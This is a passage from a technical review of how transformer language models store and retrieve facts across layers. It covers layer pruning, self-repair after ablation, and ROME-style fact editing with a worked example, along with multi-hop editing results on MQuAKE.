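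Later layers may also cancel some of the early layers' output, although the account above assumes that layers mostly add to one another's work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer just below, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions are the same length, a layer cancels roughly a fifth of what the layer below wrote. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the stack.

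Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family that provided the main evidence for enrichment by early MLPs. The view that attributes accumulate across layers may therefore fit GPT-2 better than newer models. But even where the next layer makes corrections, it keeps most of the previous layer's contribution and strengthens some directions.

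### Whether models form early summaries

If a model's early layers compressed the input into a summary, later layers could work from the summary alone. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, using GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They fine-tuned each model to 93–96% accuracy on RuleTaker, a set of short puzzles with the answers true, false or unknown, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

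In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the states at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient. Setting them to zero ruined the answers, while setting all the other states to zero left performance high. The same was true of only one layer in DeepSeek-Coder and none in Gemma.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped in hidden states from other prompts. In a rule of the form "If A, then B", they replaced the state at B with one from a different rule and checked whether the model answered as if the new word had been in the prompt. In GPT-2, this worked about 50% of the time in the first layer but about 5% by layer 6. In the other two models, the success rate started at 25–30% and fell in a similar way. Past a certain depth, changing the original word's state makes little difference because the model has already moved the information elsewhere.

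For rules of the form "All A are B", by contrast, the success rate never fell below about 40% in any model and was roughly constant across layers in DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as the models returning to the rule in every layer. A constant rate could also appear if the models gave the expected answer to about 40% of these questions without any swap.

So there is no general early summary that all three models reuse. The study tested information supplied in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights. Even when a later layer returns to a word, it uses the hidden state at that word's position and does not rerun the earlier layers.

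Early layers may be poorly suited to summarising long passages. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind proposed, in a post from a series on factual recall, that roughly the first 10–20% of layers specialise in nearby tokens. They compared the final token's hidden state in each long prompt with its state when the prompt was cut to its last five tokens. If a layer uses only nearby text, the two states should match. The similarity was highest in the early layers, declined gradually up to about layer 10 and then levelled off. It was never perfect, so the specialisation is only partial.

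Keeping five tokens preserved the state much better than keeping one, even after the first layer. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that early states mostly reflect the current token's own embedding. Fragments of words matched especially well, and punctuation matched poorly, which fits the idea that full stops and commas sometimes gather information from further back.

This evidence suggests that much of the early layers' work is assembling names and words from their pieces, so damaging these layers can harm recall regardless of where the facts are stored. Running the early layers again on later states could also work poorly, because those states carry far more long-range context than early layers normally receive.

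### Removing the deeper layers

Deleting layers permanently is a cruder test, but it applies to large models and standard benchmarks. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that a model should survive the loss of layers that barely change the hidden state. For a block of *n* layers starting at layer *l*, they measured the angle between the state x_l that enters the block and the state x_(l+n) that leaves it:

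d = (1/π) · arccos( x_l · x_(l+n) / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_(l+n)‖) )

They removed the block of layers with the smallest distance *d*, joined the layers on either side, and usually fine-tuned the model a little on web text to repair the damage. Apart from the final layer, which is important, the smallest distances were generally among the deeper layers.

Models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem-solving where guessing scores 25%. As more layers were removed, accuracy stayed fairly flat, then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen.

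Other abilities were more fragile. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) fell as soon as any layers were removed. Prediction of ordinary web text also worsened steadily. MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so writing out reasoning does not explain the difference.

Gromov and colleagues conclude that shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while deeper ones matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning. Another possibility they give is that training fails to make good use of the deeper layers. They leave open whether knowledge is stored in the shallow layers or spread across all of them.

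### How the choice of layers changes the result

The division between knowledge and reasoning depends partly on how researchers choose which layers to remove. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, show that a layer that barely changes the direction of the hidden state can still be essential, because later layers amplify its small contribution. For example, layer 16 of the model OLMo looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

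Their alternative is to remove each layer in turn and measure the loss of accuracy directly:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

A layer's importance can be scored by removing it, with 0 meaning no difference and 1 meaning that accuracy falls to chance. These scores vary widely between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced the result on a set of mathematics problems by about 41%, but on a set of coding problems by only about 1%. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved the mathematics result by about 25% and reduced the coding result by about 6%.

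Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated Gromov and colleagues' comparison, using Llama-3-8B. When they chose which layers to remove by cosine similarity, they saw much the same pattern, in which MMLU accuracy held up at first while GSM8K and HellaSwag accuracy declined. When they chose layers by measured accuracy instead, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and removing two layers barely changed its accuracy on GSM8K. So at least some layers are dispensable for these tasks too.

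They also removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B without healing it, using different data to choose what to cut. Guessing scores 25% on both tests below.

| How they chose what to remove | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 65.1% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on the same test's training set | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy on a mixture of eight tests | 58.0% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy on easy science questions | 44.8% | 73.6% |
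| Cosine similarity on the mixture | 44.1% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy on web text | 28.5% | 60.2% |

The same model can lose a quarter of its layers and keep nearly all of its MMLU score or almost none of it. Removing layers with the cosine method reduced the model's margin above chance by about half on MMLU but by less than a fifth on HellaSwag. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning would predict a larger loss on HellaSwag.

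Fine-tuning after layers are removed makes the results even harder to interpret. A model that had lost a random quarter of its layers did about as well after fine-tuning as one that had lost a carefully chosen quarter. If the choice of layers hardly matters, performance after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the missing layers stored. Hinostroza and colleagues also found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another, so a layer's importance depends on which other layers are present.

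### From removable layers to shallow knowledge

The pruning results do not establish that knowledge is in the early layers. One reason is that so many layers remain after pruning. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and removing 40% of them leaves 48. If the removed block comes from just below the final layer, the remaining layers include everything from the bottom of the stack to well past the middle. The result is equally compatible with storage around a third of the way up, where Meng and colleagues found their peak, and with storage at the halfway point.

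Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose layers 20 and 60 both store a fact. Deleting layer 60 leaves the copy in layer 20 intact, so the model still answers a single-fact question correctly. This shows that the deep copy is unnecessary for that question, but a two-hop question might still need it. Pruning tests whether deep layers are necessary for knowledge, so it doesn't settle the third claim, which is about whether they contain it.

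Deep layers might also be dispensable because they do little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on one another, and that deeper models seem to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises one proposed cause, which is that the common practice of rescaling each sublayer's input can let the residual stream grow with depth until a deep layer's contribution barely changes it.

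Results also depend on the test format. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to select the right answer, which is easier than generating it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruned models on questions they could answer in both formats before pruning. The pruned models often failed to generate the answer but could still select it from a list. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it is a poor guide to whether a pruned model can retrieve a fact unaided, as it must when it needs a bridge entity.

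Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found a similar split. Only the first few layers were critical when they scored models by the likelihood of given answers, but the middle and deep layers became indispensable when the models had to generate text. They still conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers and that reasoning relies on deeper ones, which gives some independent support to the view of Gromov and colleagues.

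Newer reasoning models can fail completely when layers are removed. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) reports cases in which removing 7 or 9 of 40 layers with two standard methods reduced scores to 0.0 on all five of its mathematics, science and coding tests. One of those tests is multiple-choice, so random guessing would have scored above zero. The pruned models had probably lost the ability to produce a usable answer, so these scores are weak evidence about which facts they still stored.

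### Self-repair after damage

Another reason small effects can be misleading is that later parts of a model often compensate for damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from other prompts. Then they compared the layer's direct effect (what it adds to the answer's score by itself) with the total change in that score.

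Disabling a layer often had a smaller total effect than direct effect. In one example, disabling attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than usual. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. At middle depths, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Disabling early layers, by contrast, had a large total effect but almost no direct one, as one would expect if they work by supplying information to later layers.

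If early MLPs have already put "baseball" into the state at "Wagner", several later attention sublayers could extract it from there, so this compensation doesn't require a backup copy of the fact in layer 20. McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the compensating layer replaces the missing information or only its effect on the final score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon across several model families when they disabled single attention heads. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the disabled head's original contribution.

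Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before producing its scores, the model rescales the final hidden state according to its length. Removing a head often shortens that state, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Replacing a head's output with zeros can exaggerate this effect. Rushing and Nanda show a case where doing so raised the right answer's score even though the head had been helping.

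### States that a model never normally meets

All of these interventions put the model into unusual conditions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that, across a wide range of methods, altered states often fall outside the range a model normally produces. Its artificial examples show that an unnatural state can activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use and still give the result the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute over how common such false confirmations are in practice. It also cites a finding that the error in these estimates grows with the distance between the original and altered states.

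Causal tracing is vulnerable to this problem because it needs a large disturbance. When Meng and colleagues used noise with a third of the usual standard deviation, the model's answers changed too little to trace. A restored run also combines a clean state at one position with noisy ones around it, which never happens in normal text. However, they got much the same map when they also corrupted the token after the subject, so the peak does not depend on one way of adding noise. The results Geva and colleagues got by zeroing early MLPs are harder to interpret, because part of the 88% drop could come from later layers receiving a state unlike any in training, rather than from the loss of stored attributes.

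## What editing facts at different depths shows

Fact editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as where the Space Needle is. People usually use it to correct or update what a model knows. Researchers have also used it to check whether the middle MLPs store facts, but it has turned out to be better suited to testing which questions a model can answer using a fact stored at a given layer. They can put a new fact in a layer they choose and see which answers change.

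### The rank-one edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editor built by Meng and colleagues, treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris". It then changes W so that the key retrieves the value.

ROME computes the key, k*, from the subject alone, without using the relation ("is located in"). It places "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random pieces of text, records the activity of the MLP's neurons at the subject's last token, and takes the average.

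ROME finds the value, v*, by searching for a vector that gives "Paris" a high probability when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The procedure doesn't require v* to resemble the way the model originally stored "Seattle".

The last step is to find the new matrix. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which implies

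W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should keep that error as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk* = v* exactly. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Substituting this into the constraint gives

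Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the value the memory currently returns. The matrix C measures how heavily existing keys use each direction, and ROME estimates it once from Wikipedia text. Its inverse shifts the change away from the directions those keys use most. The update is "rank one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

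As an invented example, suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The memory holds four copies of the key (1, 0) and one copy of the key (0, 1), so C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The new subject has the key k* = (1, 1). W maps this key to (2, 1), but the target value is v* = (2, 6).

- C⁻¹k* = (1/4, 1)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1/4 + 1 = 5/4
- Λ = ((2, 6) − (2, 1)) / (5/4) = (0, 4)
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4)

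The new matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), and it returns (2, 6) for k*, as required. The common key (1, 0) now returns (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), while the rare key (0, 1) returns (0, 5) instead of (0, 1). Any edit that meets the constraint has to add two numbers, a and b, that sum to 5 in the second row, at a cost of 4a² + b² in squared error. Choosing 1 and 4 costs 20, whereas an even split would cost 31.25. So the formula does the least damage possible, but it still changes the output for every key that overlaps with k*. (A real MLP has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid overlap.)

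ROME works well on single facts. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for the purpose. In GPT-J, editing made the new answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing.

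Meng and colleagues also tried editing facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best around layer 18, at the subject's last token, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effect. They took this match as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

That match is between averages over many facts. If edits work best where a model stores a fact, the match should also hold for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that it does not.

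They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured the success of an edit as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9. They put the tracing effect on a similar scale, as the share of the lost probability that comes back after restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.

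At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see what predicts a good edit:

| What the regression used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, tracing a particular fact adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. One reason is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But the results were similar with other measures of success, with other editing methods, and when the task was to erase or strengthen a fact. Across all these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing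 added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in GPT-J. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Edits in layers 4 to 9 still worked for these facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what the other layers supply. If so, an edit at layer 6 that produces "Paris" shows that layer 6 can hold such a fact, but not where the model had stored "Seattle". They think causal tracing measures something different, where hidden states carry information, and don't conclude that it is wrong.

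*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of overriding. After a ROME edit, the original answer was still among GPT-J's ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases.

So editing is a poor way to find out where training stored a fact. But because the editor chooses where a new fact goes, researchers can put one in layer 5 and test whether the model can use it to answer every question that depends on it.

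### Where GPT-J looks up a fact about an unnamed subject

The usual test is MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023. Its most widely used version has 3,000 chains of two to four facts, each with a question about the end of the chain. Invented edits change at least one fact in each chain, and the model has to answer as if the changes were true.

The position of the edited fact matters a great deal. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. In "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", this fact is the first hop, and its subject, Spain, appears in the prompt. In "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", it is the second hop, and the model has to infer that the country is Spain.

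In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to see how an unedited GPT-J, which has 28 layers, handles the second kind of question. The unnamed subject (Spain) peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer (Madrid) in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named Spain directly, Spain did not peak before the answer appeared. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the peaks show the order of events but not the strength of each signal.

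An experiment tested whether the subject's peak matters by altering the hidden state at the last token so that the logit lens gave "Spain" the lowest possible score, while other words' scores changed as little as possible. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 reduced the final probability of the answer. Suppressing an unrelated word instead had no clear effect.

They then did the same to the outputs of individual MLPs, found an effect in layers 17 to 21, and concluded that the model uses the unnamed subject to retrieve the answer from deeper MLPs. The second experiment supports this less than it seems to, because it removed the subject from an MLP's output and measured the answer's probability in that same output. It never tested how the MLP responds to a different input. The words "Spain" and "Madrid" may also have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix, in which case suppressing one would partly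 suppress the other. Using an unrelated word as a control does not rule this out.

Studies with other methods also point to the upper half of the stack. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, estimated how much each component of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large contributes to two-hop answers. Over 100 questions, MLPs dominated in the first eleven layers, and there was another cluster of important MLPs around layers 17 to 22. In one worked case, they compared the chain from the game Crysis 2 through its developer, Crytek, to English with the single step from Crytek to English. The components that only the longer chain used were mostly in the middle and late layers. (A longer prompt might recruit extra components anyway, and this comparison covers a single example.)

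### Why shallow edits leave the second hop unchanged

These results suggest why an edit to an early layer fails on the second hop. ROME's key is the pattern of activity that the word "Spain" produces in a layer such as layer 5. The question about Barcelona never contains the word "Spain", and a representation of Spain reaches the last token only about ten layers later. By then the edited MLP has already run on an input that did not match its key. The edit does not change whatever supplies "Madrid" at that later depth, so the model still outputs "Madrid".

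Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, another method that edits shallow MLPs. When the prompts were phrased as questions, GPT-J gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time if the edited fact was the first hop and 2.9% if it was the second.

Their remedy, IFMET, makes two edits. The first is an ordinary shallow edit using a prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". The second changes deeper MLPs using a two-hop prompt, such as the one about Barcelona. The table shows their results on all 3,000 cases when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. The "old answer" is the one that was correct before the edit.

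| Position of edited fact in the chain | Answer given | Before editing | Shallow edit | Shallow and deep edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Old | 38.4% | 23.6% | 20.2% |
| Start | New | 6.0% | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Middle | Old | 35.9% | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| Middle | New | 16.9% | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| End | Old | 44.3% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| End | New | 7.0% | 6.5% | 33.4% |

For facts at the end of the chain, the shallow edit barely reduced the old answers and did not increase the new ones. Adding deep edits increased the new answers about fivefold. Neither treatment had much effect on facts in the middle of a chain, and the account of shallow and deep storage does not explain why.

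The gain depended on both editing deeper layers and using the two-hop prompt. On a smaller set of questions, the shallow edit alone scored 15.9% and the full method 28.4%. Using the two-hop prompt on shallow layers gave 15.1%, and using the ordinary prompt on deep layers gave 17.7%. Zhang and colleagues built their two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, which could have made the test questions easier. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same prompts didn't help in the shallow layers.

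Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, reach a similar view by editing selected neurons in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They distinguish "value" neurons, which add information about the answer, from "query" neurons, which activate the value neurons. Accuracy fell by about 40% when the edit skipped the layers with important value neurons, and by about 17% when it skipped the query layers. Both kinds of layer therefore seem to matter, which counts against methods that change only one place.

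### Putting copies of a fact in several layers

The most systematic test of depth is by He et al., who used ROME to place the same fact in different layers of GPT-J, first one layer at a time and then several at once. They took 240 first-hop cases and 359 second-hop cases from MQuAKE. They measured specificity on 100 facts from CounterFact, as the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still ranked the true answer above the injected one.

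| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact first | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0 |

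With one copy, accuracy generally falls with the depth of the edit for first-hop facts and rises for second-hop facts. A first-hop fact is most useful in layer 5 and a second-hop fact in layer 20. The rise for second-hop facts is small, from about 14 correct answers to about 36, partly because late edits often fail even on a direct question if its wording differs from the prompt used for the edit. For second-hop facts, the model answered 79.7% of rephrased questions correctly after an edit to layer 5 but only 28.1% after an edit to layer 20. He et al. attribute this partly to the key. The average cosine similarity between the keys for the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

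Dividing two-hop accuracy by accuracy on the rephrased direct question roughly corrects for this. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 31% to 10% for first-hop facts and rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop facts, a much clearer reversal than in the raw scores.

### How much of the gain is over-strong editing

In the bottom half of the table, six copies give four times the second-hop accuracy of the best single copy, but the model's specificity collapses. For 83% of the prompts about similar subjects, it ranks the injected answer above the true one. Its fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, drops from 620.9 with one copy in layer 5 to 289.8 with six.

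That kind of damage can raise the second-hop score by itself. Suppose the edit places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, and the question is which country contains the tallest building in the world. The right answer is "Spain", which the edit makes the model more likely to say. A model that answered "Spain" to any question about a building's location would get this question right without identifying the building.

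Repeating the edited answer does not help with first-hop facts. If the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the right answer to a question about which country the tallest building is in is "France", and a model that outputs "Eiffel Tower" is wrong. In these cases, accuracy fell from 28.3% with one copy to 23.3% with six.

The contrast is sharper when we consider how often the six-copy model answered each half of the question separately. In the second-hop cases, it answered the first half correctly 50.1% of the time and the second half 91.6% of the time. If success on the two halves were independent, it would know both facts in about 46% of cases. It answered the full question in 39.8%, so it would have to combine the facts successfully almost nine times out of ten when it knew both. In the first-hop cases, it would know both facts about 86% of the time but answered the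 full question only 23.3% of the time, or roughly one success in four. The questions differ between the two sets, but it's hard to see why the same model would be three times better at combining facts in one of them.

The model with copies in layers 5 and 20 scored 6.4% on second-hop facts, compared with 10.0% for the model with a copy in layer 20 alone. If only position mattered, the model with two copies should have done at least as well. He and colleagues computed each edit separately on the original model and then combined them, so each copy was strong enough to change the answer by itself, and several together have a much stronger effect than any one of them was designed to have.

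Most of the rise to 39.8% therefore probably comes from over-strong editing, though the data don't show exactly how much. Specificity is also an imperfect guide, since it was the same with five copies as with six while accuracy rose by 14.5 points. A better control would be to ask two-hop questions with the same relation but a different, unedited building, and count how often the model still answered "Spain".

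He and colleagues describe a related problem for first-hop facts, in which the new intermediate answer displaces the final one. By their measure, this accounted for 3.2% of otherwise correct answers before editing and 55.8% after an edit with six copies. The counts behind these percentages do not match the accuracies in their main results, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

The deep edits in IFMET could also improve accuracy just by making the model repeat the new object, which is usually the right answer when the edited fact is at the end of the chain. However, IFMET also raised accuracy from 12.1% to 20.2% for facts at the start of the chain, where repeating the new object would not normally help.

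### Early and late editors fail at opposite hops

If a first-hop fact must be early and a second-hop fact late, editors that always use the same depth should have opposite weaknesses. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, compared ROME with WISE, which adds a second set of weights to a late MLP and switches to it when the input resembles an edited fact. They describe both kinds of edit with one formula:

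MLP output = W x + G(x) · δ(x)

Here δ(x) is the change that the edit makes, and G(x) is 1 if the input x matches the edited subject and 0 otherwise. An early edit fails on the second hop because the subject appears after the edited layer, so G(x) stays at 0. A late edit fails on the first hop because the model has already retrieved the old bridge entity and begun to use it by the time G(x) becomes 1.

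| Model | Editor | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME (early) | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | WISE (late) | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME (early) | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE (late) | 8.3% | 33.6% |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, but the differences vary in size. ROME's difference on Qwen is only about two points. After editing with WISE, Llama still answered half of the first-hop questions correctly, although on this account an edit in the late layers should come too late to help with them.

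Yao and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a depth. Their method, CaKE, fine-tunes small additions to the weights in many layers on invented exercises that use the new fact. If the fact is that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours and asks for the citizenship of "the person in green". Another states that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and asks which page mentions the person's country. The first is meant to store the fact in later layers, and the second to make the model use it as a first step. On MQuAKE's main set of invented edits, CaKE raised Llama-3-8B's multi-hop accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 17.6% for ROME and 23.2% for the team's reimplementation of IFMET.

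Most of this gain seems to be on questions whose answer is the new fact itself. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) points out that 241 of 300 two-hop test cases in a later version of MQuAKE end in the edited object, and that plain fine-tuning already answers 81–89% of such questions. Shi therefore looked separately at 213 questions in which an unedited fact follows the edited one. On these, CaKE scored 27%, 34% and 31% in three models, while plain fine-tuning scored 30% in each. The unedited models answered 51–54% of the same chains with their original facts.

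### A new fact in the wrong form

Shi's results also show that an edit can fail for reasons other than how deep the model stores the next fact. After fine-tuning, a model may correctly state that someone is a citizen of Japan, yet give the wrong name when asked for the head of state of that person's country. Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the country with the hidden state for the country's name in "This is about Japan". At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase's state was closer to the new country's than to the old one's in 38% of questions after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE, up from 23% before any edit. In most cases, then, the step that looks up the head of state was still receiving a representation closer to the old country.

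To check that this was the cause, Shi replaced the state at the end of the phrase with the unedited model's state for the new country. Inserting this state in an earlier layer raised Qwen's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could already supply Japan's head of state when given a usable representation of Japan.

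Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, builds this into the edit. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the edited model's state at the end of the descriptive phrase and e is the original model's state for the new entity's name. A second penalty keeps other subjects of the same relation where they were. LEGIBLE answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the 213 questions in the three models, more than the unedited models managed with their own facts. A wrong answer on a two-hop question is thus weak evidence that the second fact is missing from later layers, since the trouble may be in the key.

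### One fact at two depths

The difference between hops also appears in newer models, on which Shi tested AlphaEdit. This editor changes early MLPs much as ROME does, but restricts the update to directions that should leave existing facts alone. It preserved 93–99% of the other facts tested, so overly strong edits are unlikely to explain its results. When the edited fact came first and the model had to continue from it, AlphaEdit scored 46–53%, close to what the models achieved with their own knowledge. It scored 2–12% when the subject of the edited fact was an unstated bridge entity.

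A shortcut could produce the same pattern. If GPT-J linked "Barcelona" to "Madrid" without passing through Spain, no edit to Spain's capital would affect the answer. Yao and colleagues examined questions that Llama-3-8B could answer even without the words for the first relation, since these are the most likely to involve shortcuts. After they edited the first fact with AlphaEdit, about 65% of the answers changed to the ones that followed from the edit. Many of these apparent shortcuts therefore seem to pass through the bridge entity, though about a third may not.

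The best-supported conclusion is that a model retrieves the same fact at different depths depending on the fact's role in the question. Early MLPs strongly influence the answer when the prompt names the subject, but when the model has to infer the subject, the answer depends on components in later layers that an early edit doesn't change.

That "something" could be a second copy of the fact in a deeper MLP, such as the one in layer 20, but it need not be. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads can map some subjects directly to their attributes. On the account of Ravfogel and colleagues, the vector for Spain could already include the capital when the model builds it, wherever that happens. Any of these would leave "Madrid" available after an edit to layer 5.

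All three possibilities make it harder to support the claim that later layers lack the facts that early layers hold. In the IFMET experiments, the unedited GPT-J answered 44.3% of the end-of-chain questions correctly, and a shallow edit changed few of those answers. So for at least some facts, the later layers can supply the second hop without going back to the early layers. The claim could still be true for the questions that GPT-J got wrong before editing, but an edit can't test this because there was no correct original answer to change.

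## Two-hop questions and feeding later states back into earlier layers

An edit to an early layer often has no effect when a question requires the edited fact only at its second step. Similarly, an unedited model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. The argument that it fails because it cannot use its early layers again comes mainly from experiments that copy a later hidden state into an earlier layer and rerun the model.

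### Facts that models know but fail to combine

The weakness persists in recent models when they answer without writing out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 200 chains of each length. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They removed chains that a model could answer without combining facts, for instance because Wikidata links the first entity directly to the last.

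DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models were given two main tests. In the memory test, the models had to supply the facts themselves, and a chain of facts counted only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. In the prompt test, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. The models correctly answered 100% of two-hop questions in the prompt test but only 37–64% from memory. With four or more hops, they correctly answered at most 12% from memory.

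The reuse argument predicts a gap like this. Attention in every layer can read the token positions of a fact stated in the prompt, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. But recalling a fact may also take more layers than copying one from the prompt, so the gap alone doesn't show that later layers lack the second fact.

Putting facts in the prompt doesn't always help either. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same models could name a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40%.

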